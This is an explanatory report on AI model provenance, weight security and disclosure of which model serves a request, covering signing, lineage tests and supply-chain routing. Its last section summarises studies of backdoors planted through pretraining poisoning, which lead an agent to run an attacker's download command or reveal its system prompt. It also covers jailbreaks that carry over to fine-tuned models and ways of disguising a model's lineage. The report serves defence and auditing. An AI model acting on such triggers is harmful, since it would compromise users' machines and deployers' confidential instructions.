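# Model Provenance, Weight Confidentiality and Deployment Transparency in AI Safety

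## The parts of an AI service and who can see them

Most people who use a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, never have a copy of it. They use a website or an app to send text to a model that one or more companies run on their servers. Model provenance, weight confidentiality and deployment transparency concern what people can find out about where such a service's model came from, who can obtain the model and the hidden instructions around it, and which model answers a given user and receives that user's data. They matter for safety because a test result or a promise applies to a particular model in a particular setting, so it is of little use to someone who does not know whether they are using that model.

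### Weights, prompts and versions

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They determine what output the model gives for an input, according to a 2024 report on publicly available weights by the US telecommunications agency NTIA. Anyone with a copy of the weights and large enough computers can run and alter the model. Some developers therefore guard the weights and offer access only through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets another program send text to the model and get text back. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers cannot then recall the weights or moderate how people use them, as NTIA notes, and users can run the model without sharing data with its developer.

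Training a model from scratch costs far more than adapting an existing one, so many companies make a derived model by changing the weights of a base model. They may fine-tune the base model (train it further on new data), merge it with other models, prune it (remove some of its weights), or quantize it (store each weight less precisely). Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so it doesn't require access to the other model's weights.

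Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. Most language models now run at 16 bits, which takes half the memory of the older 32, according to *Provider Routing*, a documentation page from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts. Versions at 8 and 4 bits are also available. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4, so the smaller version is much cheaper to run. But rounding the weights to fewer bits, called quantization, can change the answers, and OpenRouter warns that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts. Two hosts can therefore advertise a model under the same name, in good faith, and run slightly different versions of it.

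The model also receives more than the user's words. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI services, describes a layer of software that assembles the full input. It combines the system prompt (instructions from the company behind the product, which the user usually doesn't see), the user's message, and any retrieved documents, notes from earlier conversations and tool results into one sequence of text. A company can change what an assistant will discuss, or what it calls itself, by editing the system prompt without changing the weights.

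According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each of the company's model IDs names a single fixed snapshot, and changed weights get a new ID. An alias, by contrast, is a pointer that a company can move. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* describes "chat-latest" as pointing to the current ChatGPT model, whose underlying snapshot OpenAI regularly replaces. Customers who want consistent behaviour can lock in a snapshot, according to OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra*. Although Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for a given ID, the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and the logic that selects each next piece of text can all change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour.

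*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) points out that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a vendor's "model" is one trained network or a system of several parts, some of them programmed by hand. It helps to reserve "model" for the weights and "service" for everything around them.

### The parties

| Party | What it does | What it can normally see |
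|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | The weights; users' text only if it also hosts the model or another party shares the text |
| Host | Runs the model on its servers, usually behind an API | A working copy of the weights; requests and answers as they pass through |
| Deployer | Builds a product on the model | The system prompt, the user's text and the answers |
| Relay | Resells access, passing requests on to another company's model | The text in both directions, usually without the weights |
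| User | Asks the question | The answer, and whatever the others choose or have to disclose |
| Auditor | Checks companies' claims independently | Non-public information to which the company grants access |
| Regulator | Sets and enforces rules | What the law or an agreement entitles it to receive |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Sources also use different terms for the roles. Zhou and colleagues use "developer" for the company that builds an application, which this report calls the deployer, and "provider" for the company that owns or licenses the model and runs it.

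How much each party controls depends on the arrangement. In a public API, the company running the model controls everything up to the interface. In a private deployment, which is common in finance, healthcare and government, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. A relay adds another company between the customer and the company running the model. Unless there is some further check, the customer has to trust the relay about which model it uses.

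### A contract on its way to a model

Suppose a lawyer at a small firm subscribes to a contract assistant that a legal-software company sells under its own brand. The lawyer pastes in a client's draft supply agreement and asks whether the termination clause favours the other side.

The text first reaches the app. The connection is encrypted, but the software company decrypts the text at its end and can read the contract. Its software attaches some relevant statutes and adds a system prompt, which may tell the model to answer as the company's own assistant and not to discuss suppliers. The company can change that prompt at any time, or name a different model in the request it sends onward. The lawyer sees only a brand, a privacy policy and possibly a line about whose technology the product uses.

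The software company has no servers for running models, so the request goes to a relay such as OpenRouter, which has a router, software that chooses where to send each request. By default, OpenRouter's router compares hosts on measured price, speed and reliability, then picks one at random, favouring the best. If that host fails, the router sends the request to another. Two lawyers who ask the same question in the same minute may therefore reach different companies. The hosts may also run the model at different precisions, unless the software company has asked for a particular one. If the software company has listed a second model as a fallback, that model may answer instead.

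The relay handles the contract in readable form. According to its privacy page, OpenRouter does not store prompts by default, with some exceptions, but it screens them in transit for child abuse material and keeps metadata such as response times and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process and companies bill for). By default, OpenRouter may send prompts to hosts that store users' data and may train on it. The software company, as OpenRouter's customer, can exclude these hosts, but the lawyer may never learn that the setting exists.

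The host controls the machines that run the model, so it could load a different file or a more heavily compressed one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is one such host. According to the *data protection* page for its Bedrock service, AWS copies the developer's model into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither prompts nor answers. Whether AWS itself keeps this text depends on the model. For Claude Fable 5.2, AWS keeps it for up to 30 days, according to its *Data retention* page, and AWS staff may review it during that time. For Claude Opus 4.8, from the same developer, AWS keeps nothing under the standard terms. If the software company has set its account to keep nothing, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 fail unless AWS has approved an exception.

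Finally, the model computes an answer. This does not change its weights, which will contain no trace of the contract unless someone saves the text and later trains the model on it. The developer may see nothing, as on Bedrock, or everything, if it runs the model itself. Either way, the developer can change what the lawyer gets by moving an alias to a new snapshot. The answer returns through the same companies, each of which could read or edit it. The lawyer sees it under the brand of the legal-software company, which may itself know little more about the model than its name. Zhou and colleagues describe the customer as handing over data and receiving the provider's claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used.

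### Three properties, three safety questions

The lawyer's firm might reasonably ask what this model was before it became a contract assistant. The developer may have fine-tuned an open-weight base model on legal text. If so, the model may have inherited weaknesses from its base, including ones that tests on contracts would never reveal. Provenance is the record or evidence that answers the firm's question. The glossary entry *provenance* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term for systems in general as the chronology of their origin, development, ownership, location and changes. A model's provenance includes the models, data and training steps that went into it.

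A second question is who else can run the model, and under what restraints. If the weights are open, anyone may run it. Some safeguards are built into the weights, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Others are separate from the weights, such as classifiers, usage monitoring and the power to close an account. A person with a copy of the weights can leave out the separate safeguards and, as NTIA notes of open models, remove the built-in ones by fine-tuning. Weight confidentiality means keeping the weights from anyone not authorised to hold them. It protects the public from misuse of the model, but it does not directly protect the privacy of the client's contract, which depends on what each company in the chain does with text.

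What the firm has read about the model may not apply to the one that answers. The firm may have approved the assistant because a developer published safety tests of a named version and a host promised to keep no data. If the router sends the contract to a 4-bit copy at another host, the promise does not bind that company, and the test results may not hold for that copy. Deployment transparency means telling users which model, version and company handle their requests and data.

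Such a disclosure can of course be false. Zhou and colleagues give the condition for a truthful one a mathematical form, as part of what they call service integrity. Let M\* be the model the customer contracted for and S the service that in fact responds. For every request x in the agreed workload,

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

S(x) and M\*(x) each stand for the whole spread of possible answers to the same question, with their probabilities, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. D is an agreed measure of the distance between the two spreads. The allowance ε covers harmless differences that come from hardware or from processing requests in batches. A second condition requires the bill to match the tokens used. A lone user such as the lawyer is badly placed to notice a substitution, because they see only one answer drawn from S(x), and either model could have produced a good answer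 about a termination clause.

None of the three properties guarantees the others. An open-weight model may have thoroughly documented origins even though its weights are public. A closed model's weights may be very well secured, and the app built on it may name the model accurately or not name it at all.

### Secret from whom

Calling part of an AI service secret is incomplete without saying who it is secret from. The software company may hide its system prompt from users, but the relay and the host both handle it in readable form. The developer's weights are secret from the public, though a host needs them to run the model. The host's name might be missing from the company's website but appear in the agreement its customers sign, so a customer such as the lawyer would know it even though the public does not.

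Regulators and auditors are a separate audience. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety and security details from the public. It proposes that independent auditors examine those details under secure access, that the public get a summary or a redacted report, and that boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full version. NTIA describes a similar gradation for weights, which a developer might give to vetted researchers but not to everyone. A company can therefore refuse to publish a fact and still be open to oversight. However, a regulator's file on a model does not help the lawyer decide whether to paste in the contract.

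### Claims, evidence and proof

A claim is a statement by someone in a position to know the truth or to mislead. Examples include the model name on the assistant's website and the model ID that a host returns with an answer.

An observation E is evidence for a claim C if it is more likely when C is true than when C is false, and its strength is the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C). The returned model ID is weak evidence because an honest host and one that has quietly substituted a cheaper model would both send the same name, so the ratio is close to 1. A better test would give the assistant and a trusted copy of the claimed model the same instructions and the same long list of questions, then compare the patterns in their answers. A close match would make some substitutions much less likely, but a closely related model might still pass.

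Proof rules out the alternatives, given certain assumptions, and it covers only the exact statement proved. For example, if the hash of a downloaded weights file (a short number computed from the file) matches the one the developer published, the file is for all practical purposes identical to the developer's. The match does not show which file a remote host has loaded. Attestation is meant to show that, through a signed statement, often from the hardware itself, of what software and weights it loaded. Neither method shows that the developer described the training data truthfully, or that the model is safe.

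The assurance an audit provides can range from little more than a company's claim to almost a proof. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies more on information from the company, while at the highest the auditor can rule out deception serious enough to matter. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. The lawyer would therefore learn little from the words "independently audited" on the assistant's website without also knowing the audit's level, its date and the version of the service examined.

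## Recording and testing where a model came from

The legal-software company in the earlier example probably did not train its own model. It may have downloaded an open-weight model from a public site, or licensed one from a start-up that says it trained the model from scratch. To find out where the model came from, the company can rely on records from earlier parties or test the model for traces of another model. Records can be exact, but they can also be wrong if a party was careless or dishonest. Tests don't need the maker's cooperation, but their results are statistical, and the strongest tests require access to the weights.

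### Hashing and signing a model file

A large model usually comes as a folder of files, including the weights in several pieces, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. So anyone who downloads the folder can check the files by recomputing their hashes, with a function such as SHA-256, and comparing them with those the developer lists.

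This works only if the list is genuine, and an attacker who can replace the weights on a website can probably replace the list beside them. A digital signature lets users detect a replaced list. The signer computes the signature from the list and a private key, and no one can produce it without that key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a common format for such signatures. OpenSSF (2025), the Open Source Security Foundation, published it in June 2025. Two months earlier, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, had announced software for signing and checking models of any size. Signers can use ordinary keys, company certificates or Sigstore, a set of tools and services first built for signing open-source software. With Sigstore, according to Google (2025) and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency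 with Sigstore*, the process is roughly this:

1. The developer's signing program computes a hash for every file in the folder and writes the hashes into one list.
2. The developer logs in through an existing account. Sigstore ties that identity to a short-lived key, so the developer has no long-term key to guard.
3. The program signs the list and stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files untouched.
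4. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signing. Anyone can search the log for signatures on malicious models.
5. The user's program recomputes the hashes, checks the signature on the list and compares the signer with the identity the user expects.

The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to enter the signer's expected identity, because an attacker can validly sign a tampered model under another name. In the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, a security company altered an open model to give a false answer about one historical fact, then uploaded it under the original developer's name with a letter missing. Google (2023) argued that if signatures were in use, such a model would either fail the check or be traceable to the attacker. However, a user who doesn't look closely at the name could still accept it.

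The signer may also be someone other than the developer. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives the commands for checking a copy of Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained, using NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that the files have not changed since NVIDIA signed them, but not that they are the files Meta released.

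A failed check also doesn't trigger anything automatically, because the signing tools leave it to users to enforce checks when they deploy a model. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges this and introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, that verifies signed models before other programs on those machines use them.

A valid signature therefore proves that a named party signed these exact files, but not how that party made them. A developer can sign a model that it trained on poisoned data, or one that it fine-tuned from someone else's model and presents as its own. Google's 2025 post says that users can trust a signed model, assuming that the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. The signature also stops matching once anyone changes the weights. If the software company quantizes a signed model, the weights files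 get new hashes, and the company has to sign the result itself.

### Bills of materials, model cards and declared parents

Other records describe what went into a model. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for describing how software was built, and Google has worked on applying it to models. An AI bill of materials is an inventory, usually of components, training datasets, foundation models and software dependencies, according to *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post by the developer ralphbean on the code page of Sigstore's model-signing project. The developer also writes that signatures, build records and bills of materials can all use the same signed format.

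The inventory would be most useful after someone finds a fault. Suppose a popular base model turns out to contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A company with a bill of materials for each product could search those lists for the model and know which products to withdraw. A signature on the inventory protects it from later tampering, but its author can still leave out a component.

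A model card describes a model's intended use, training and test results. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, the card is a text file that the uploader writes. In one field the uploader can name a base model and say whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter (a small set of extra weights), a merge or a quantized copy. The site displays a family tree based on these declarations. But uploaders can leave the field empty or fill it in wrongly. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, point out that model cards depend on honest distributors, and that someone who redistributes a model can falsify its card.

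Some developers have a reason to misstate a model's origin. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, imagine a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained its own from scratch, avoiding the licence terms. Honest developers also make mistakes. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a model called pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study training. According to its documentation, the model was trained on a large text collection with the duplicates removed. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found overwhelming statistical evidence that it had learned from the version with the duplicates left in.

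### Proving a training history

A developer could instead keep evidence that lets others check how it trained a model. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights at intervals during training) and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks a stretch between two checkpoints, repeats the training on the recorded data and checks whether the result is close to the second checkpoint. The match is rarely exact because different chips round numbers slightly differently. The verifier therefore has to allow some error, which a forger can try to exploit.

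For a hypothetical model with 7 billion weights, a checkpoint from which training can resume typically holds each weight and two running averages per weight, or about 84 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. Saving one every 1,000 steps over 100,000 steps takes 8.4 terabytes, a minor expense for a company that can train such a model. Checking is far more expensive, because repeating all 100 of the 1,000-step stretches takes as much computing as the original training. A verifier who repeats five stretches at random uses 5% of that computing, but has only a 5% chance of catching a developer who faked a single stretch.

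The verifier also needs the training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that copyright liability or competition may make developers unwilling to disclose it. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier without revealing the underlying data, could in principle avoid the disclosure, but producing one takes many times more computing than the training it covers. None of these methods helps with most models already in circulation because, as Thakur and Khoury observe, their developers did not keep the necessary records.

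Signed statements require far fewer resources. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of them from the training data through the weights and any quantized version to each answer. The developer would hash the training data in a tree structure, so that one short number commits it to the whole collection. This would stop the developer from changing its account of the data later, but would not show that it trained the model on that data and nothing else. The proposal is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and is not a standard. The draft expires on 2 October 2026.

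### Comparing two sets of weights

When records are missing or doubtful, someone who has the weights of two models can look for structure that one inherited from the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents tests based on the random weights with which training begins. The null hypothesis, which the tester tries to reject, is that the two models started from independent random weights.

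A language model is a stack of blocks, and each block contains thousands of hidden units with their own weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, because a developer can shuffle them and rearrange the connected weights to match without changing the model's answers. Unit 17 of one model therefore has no special relation to unit 17 of an unrelated model. But fine-tuning adjusts the weights without reordering the units, so unit 17 of a fine-tuned copy still resembles unit 17 of its parent.

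In the simplest test, the tester measures how similar the two sets of weights are, then shuffles the first model's units T times and measures again after each shuffle. If k of the shuffled copies are at least as similar to the second model as the original is, then

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

This p-value is the probability of a match at least this close if the models are unrelated. With 99 shuffles it cannot fall below 0.01, and lowering that minimum takes more computation.

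A faster version pairs each unit of one model with a similar unit of the other, using each unit once, and measures how well the pairing preserves the original order. For unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle, so a standard formula gives the p-value directly. Each of the L blocks yields its own p-value, and Fisher's method combines them:

X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

For unrelated models, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. Modest evidence adds up quickly. For example, if each of 32 blocks gave a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 1 in 60 million.

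Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 7B, which make 210 pairs. In all 69 related pairs, the faster tests gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, the mathematics model Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta used for Llama 2. For unrelated pairs, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should. The researchers also trained two models with the same data and architecture but different random starting weights. The tests gave no sign that they were related, so shared data alone does not seem to cause false positives.

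They then examined Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had confirmed the leak. The p-value against Llama 2 70B was again too small to represent. Two other models of the same size and architecture gave 0.57 and 0.54, as expected for unrelated models. The test shows only that Miqu-70B and Llama 2 70B share an origin, but Miqu-70B must be the descendant because Meta had trained and published Llama 2 first.

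A dishonest developer can defeat the simple tests by shuffling the hidden units of a stolen model, which takes almost no work and leaves its answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a more robust test around two weight matrices that feed the same hidden units. Anyone shuffling the units must rearrange both matrices in the same way, or the model's answers change. The tester pairs the units of the two models twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the two pairings agree. They largely agree if the models are related, however the units were shuffled, and only by chance if the models are unrelated.

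An extended version of *Independence Tests for Language Models* compares the tests on a disguised copy of Llama 2 7B. The simple test on weights missed the copy, with a p-value of 0.52, while the robust test gave a value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The robust test has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its results over 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as true p-values would be. It also still worked when the researchers replaced single layers of a fine-tuned model with newly trained ones.

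The robust test can also trace parts of a model. Meta said it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The test matched all 28 blocks of the smaller model to blocks of the larger one, and found that blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no counterpart.

Thakur and Khoury get past shuffling by a shorter route. In most modern language models, each block adds a correction to its input. One matrix, W_in, carries the input to the hidden units and another, W_out, carries the result back. Their method multiplies the two:

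M = W_out W_in

If someone reorders the hidden units with a permutation P, W_in becomes P W_in and W_out becomes W_out Pᵀ. PᵀP cancels in the product M, so M stays the same and the tester doesn't need to work out how the units were reordered.

M alone is not enough to establish ancestry, because training pushes it towards a similar pattern in every model: a large component along its diagonal. The researchers subtract that component, leaving

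R = M − (tr(M) / d) I

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the width of the matrix and I is the identity matrix. The lineage score is the average similarity between the R of each block in one model and the R of the matching block in the other. It is close to 1 for close relatives and close to 0 for unrelated models. Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 against Meta's chat version and 0.996 against Vicuna, a well-known fine-tune. Against seven models with the same architecture that other groups had trained independently, it never scored above 0.0004.

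The formal evidence is weaker than that very wide gap suggests. The method classifies two models as related if their score exceeds the highest score among n models known to be independent, which guarantees only a p-value of at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.125 with seven such models. Few architectures have many independently trained examples, so the method often cannot give the tiny p-values of Zhu and colleagues, even when the answer seems obvious. It also requires the two models to have the same width and number of blocks, unlike Zhu and colleagues' robust test.

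### Comparing answers

A customer who can only send questions to a model cannot compare weights and has to compare answers instead. A test of which model an API serves checks for a close match with one known model, but a lineage test has to identify a parent even after fine-tuning has changed the child's answers. It is unclear how much agreement should count as evidence, because two unrelated models will often give the same answer just from having learned the same language.

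Nikolić and colleagues set the threshold for agreement by comparing the suspect with control models that are not its ancestors. The tester writes T short random prompts whose next token is hard to guess, leaving out any that almost every model would continue in the same way. The tester gives these prompts to the suspect, the candidate parent and m control models, and records each model's most likely next token. μ is the share of prompts on which the suspect and the candidate agree, and μᵢ is the same share for the suspect and control model i.

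The tester then works out whether μ exceeds each μᵢ by more than chance would explain. For two proportions, a standard z-score is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √[(μ(1 − μ) + μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)) / T]

Each z-score gives a p-value. Comparing the candidate with many controls makes a fluke more likely, so the method applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction. For m comparisons, it sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with a limit of 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest. The tester declares the candidate a parent only if every p-value passes.

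Suppose the software company suspects that its start-up supplier fine-tuned a particular open model. On 1,000 prompts, the supplier's model agrees with the suspected parent 62% of the time and with the best control 44% of the time. Dividing the difference of 0.18 by the denominator of about 0.022 gives a z of about 8.2. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 10¹⁶ tries. With only 40 prompts and the same percentages, the denominator rises to 0.11 and z falls to 1.6. The best control has the largest p-value, so it gets the most lenient limit, 0.05. Its p-value is now just over that limit, so the company could not conclude anything from 40 prompts.

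If the company has no single parent in mind, a second version of the algorithm takes a list of candidate parents. It finds which candidate or control model agrees most with the suspect model. If the closest match is a control, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it tests whether that candidate's lead over all the other models is statistically significant.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this second version on over 600 models from Hugging Face, ranging from 30 million to 4 billion weights. Precision is the share of the tester's positive verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of derived models that it finds. The results for two sets of models were:

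| Prompts per model | Precision, 1 to 4 billion weights | Recall, 1 to 4 billion weights | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall, under 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Precision falls as the number of prompts rises because the tester can detect smaller similarities, some of which come from similar training data rather than descent. The correction for multiple tests limits errors from chance, but not errors that arise because unrelated models really are alike.

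More prompts can't raise recall much, because the algorithm can name only the model most similar to the suspect, and that model was the true parent in 93% of cases in one set and 89% in the other. The researchers did get similar accuracy from 500 prompts instead of 3,000 by selecting those on which known models disagreed most.

Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. Two unrelated coding models will agree more with each other than with a general one, so a tester without coding models among the controls may mistake a shared speciality for descent. Precision also depends on how common derived models are, and they made up 383 of the 531 smaller models. If most of the models were original work, a larger share of the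 same tester's accusations would be false.

Kuditipudi and colleagues doubt that similar outputs are reliable evidence of a model's origin. They found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more like each other than like their own derivatives. Zhu and colleagues saw the same problem when they compared output probabilities. Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than some unrelated models did. Nikolić and colleagues reduce this problem by using control models, but their precision figures show that some of it remains.

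### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose testing for traces of training order instead of general similarity. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model tends to retain text from late in training better than text from early in training. Models derived from it inherit this pattern. To test a suspect model, the developer measures the probability that the model assigns to each of a set of passages from the developer's training data, then checks whether those probabilities rise with the passages' position in training. An unrelated model could reflect the developer's random shuffle only by chance, even if it was trained on exactly the same text, so the test gives exact p-values.

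The correlations are small, between about 0.001 and 0.1, so the developer needs many passages. For a small correlation r over n passages, the test statistic is roughly r√n. A correlation of 0.01 gives a statistic of 1 on 10,000 passages, which could easily occur by chance, and 10 on a million, which is very strong evidence of a real correlation. The researchers tested over 40 fine-tunes of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. For EleutherAI's mislabelled model, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the training order with duplicates and 0.9 for the order in the documentation.

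The test works best when the API returns the probability of each token, though the researchers also got a significant result by estimating probabilities from text alone. Only someone with the training record can run the test, so outsiders such as the software company cannot. To let a third party confirm a result, the researchers suggest that the developer disclose the order of just part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

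### Tests for image models

Companies fine-tune image generators as they do language models, and some present the results as original. In *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Ha, Ding and colleagues send detailed prompts to a suspect model and to a pool of known base models. They use a general-purpose program to extract visual features from the images, then measure how far the distribution of the suspect's features is from each base model's. They then use a statistical test to determine whether the suspect is a fine-tune and, if so, of which base. They report high accuracy across seven widely used base models and many of their fine-tunes, including when someone had edited the images or slightly altered the weights. They also traced models from popular online platforms.

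Chen, Tan and colleagues (November 2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, got more mixed results when they tried to confirm which families 25 documented relatives of known image models belonged to. Their score ranked a true family member above an outsider 92% of the time. The method often traced light fine-tunes and merges to the right base model, but rarely did so for models heavily fine-tuned for a particular artistic style. Playground v2, which its makers trained from scratch using the architecture of the popular model SDXL, looked no closer to SDXL than to two older models, so the method does not simply recognise a shared design.

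### Where the tests fail

Heavy retraining weakens all these signals, though it doesn't always erase them. After Meta trained Code Llama extensively on computer code, it scored only 0.336 against Llama 2 on Thakur and Khoury's measure, which was still far above any unrelated model. In the training-order test, three fine-tunes of EleutherAI's models gave p-values above 10⁻⁵, and all three had become much worse than their parent at predicting ordinary text. This suggests that a company that retrains a model enough to hide its origin may also lose much of the model's value.

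A deliberate attack may hide a model's origin with less loss of performance. When Thakur and Khoury altered small test networks specifically to lower the lineage score, performance fell by 1.5% when the score reached the level of unrelated models, and by 12% when it was reliably below that level. They did not try the attack on large language models. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the supplier doesn't know about the test and isn't trying to evade it, so their accuracy figures don't apply to a supplier who is trying to evade it.

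By design, tests on weights do not detect distillation, because a student model that starts from fresh random weights inherits none of its teacher's, however closely it copies the answers. In experiments by Thakur and Khoury on small language models, distilled students scored 0.002 against their teachers, about the same as unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues likewise count a distilled model as independent. A weights test that finds no match therefore does not rule out that the developer trained on another company's outputs. A test on outputs might detect the resemblance, but could not show whether it came from distillation, fine-tuning or shared data.

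The true parent may also be missing from the list of candidates. Outsiders can't compare a model's weights with those of a closed model, and they can compare its answers only with those of models they know about and can query. If the supplier built its model from an unpublished one, the method of Nikolić and colleagues may find no parent, or may identify a published relative of the true parent. Many of the tests also can't show which of two related models is the parent. To determine that, an investigator needs release dates or other records, whose reliability depends on who wrote them.

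Most of the evidence comes from fairly small models. Nikolić and colleagues tested models with up to 4 billion weights, and Kuditipudi and colleagues went up to 12 billion. Zhu and colleagues went up to 70 billion, but only for a few comparisons. The leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Large models trained on much the same public text might give the same answers more often, which would make it harder to identify a model's parent from its answers alone.

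Nikolić and colleagues also ran downloaded models on their own machines, where they could read the most likely next token after any prompt. A finished product is harder to test. The contract assistant adds a system prompt and retrieved statutes to everything the lawyer types, so its next words could be quite different from those of another product built on the same model, or it could give the same refusal as a product built on a different one.

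## What a model's origin says about its safety

Suppose the legal-software company has found out which open-weight model its supplier started from. It can look up what is known about that model, but it has to judge how much still applies after the supplier's fine-tuning. Researchers study this by planting a flaw or a trait in one model, training another from it and checking what remains. So far, flaws seem to survive further training more reliably than safeguards do.

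### Backdoors and shared weaknesses

For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. About one token in a thousand came from poisoned documents that resembled ordinary technical writing, such as forum answers. According to these documents, a certain kind of file path calls for a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. This training used worked examples, then preferred answers, then reinforcement learning.

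The backdoor survived all three stages. For the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt containing the trigger. It issued the malicious command at least once on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. A single attempt would succeed less often, but an agent in wide use would meet the trigger many times. After the third stage, the rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one, so larger models may be more vulnerable, although even the largest model tested was far smaller than leading models. A rarer and more conspicuous trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even in the largest model.

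Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of clean tasks, and at the largest size they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. Testing the base model for the backdoor might not have helped much either, because the backdoor rarely worked until the first stage of clean training taught the model the format of a conversation. A company could therefore test a base model, find little wrong, and then make the backdoor work through its own harmless fine-tuning.

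Fine-tuning a model for a different purpose can weaken a backdoor without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt when the input reaches a certain length. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one made from a clean base, so its accuracy would have given a buyer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

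Weaknesses that nobody planted can also pass to derived models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied eight open models and five fine-tuned versions of each. They found that jailbreaks developed on a base model usually work best on that model's own descendants. However, *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that, for models that also accept images, an image that jailbreaks the base model often fails after full fine-tuning unless the attacker designed it with such changes in mind. Still, an attacker who knows which base model a product was built on can practise on a private copy without the deployer noticing. The deployer can use the same knowledge to test its product against the base model's known jailbreaks before release.

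### Political censorship

Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A company can enforce this with a filter on its website, which would not affect people who download the weights. But in *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, censors its answers even when it runs on a user's own machine, so the behaviour is in the weights. They collected about 10,030 questions that R1 censored, after discarding any that one of three American models treated as harmful. In 97.3% of cases R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused outright. Because they kept only censored questions, the collection shows what form the censorship takes but not how common it is.

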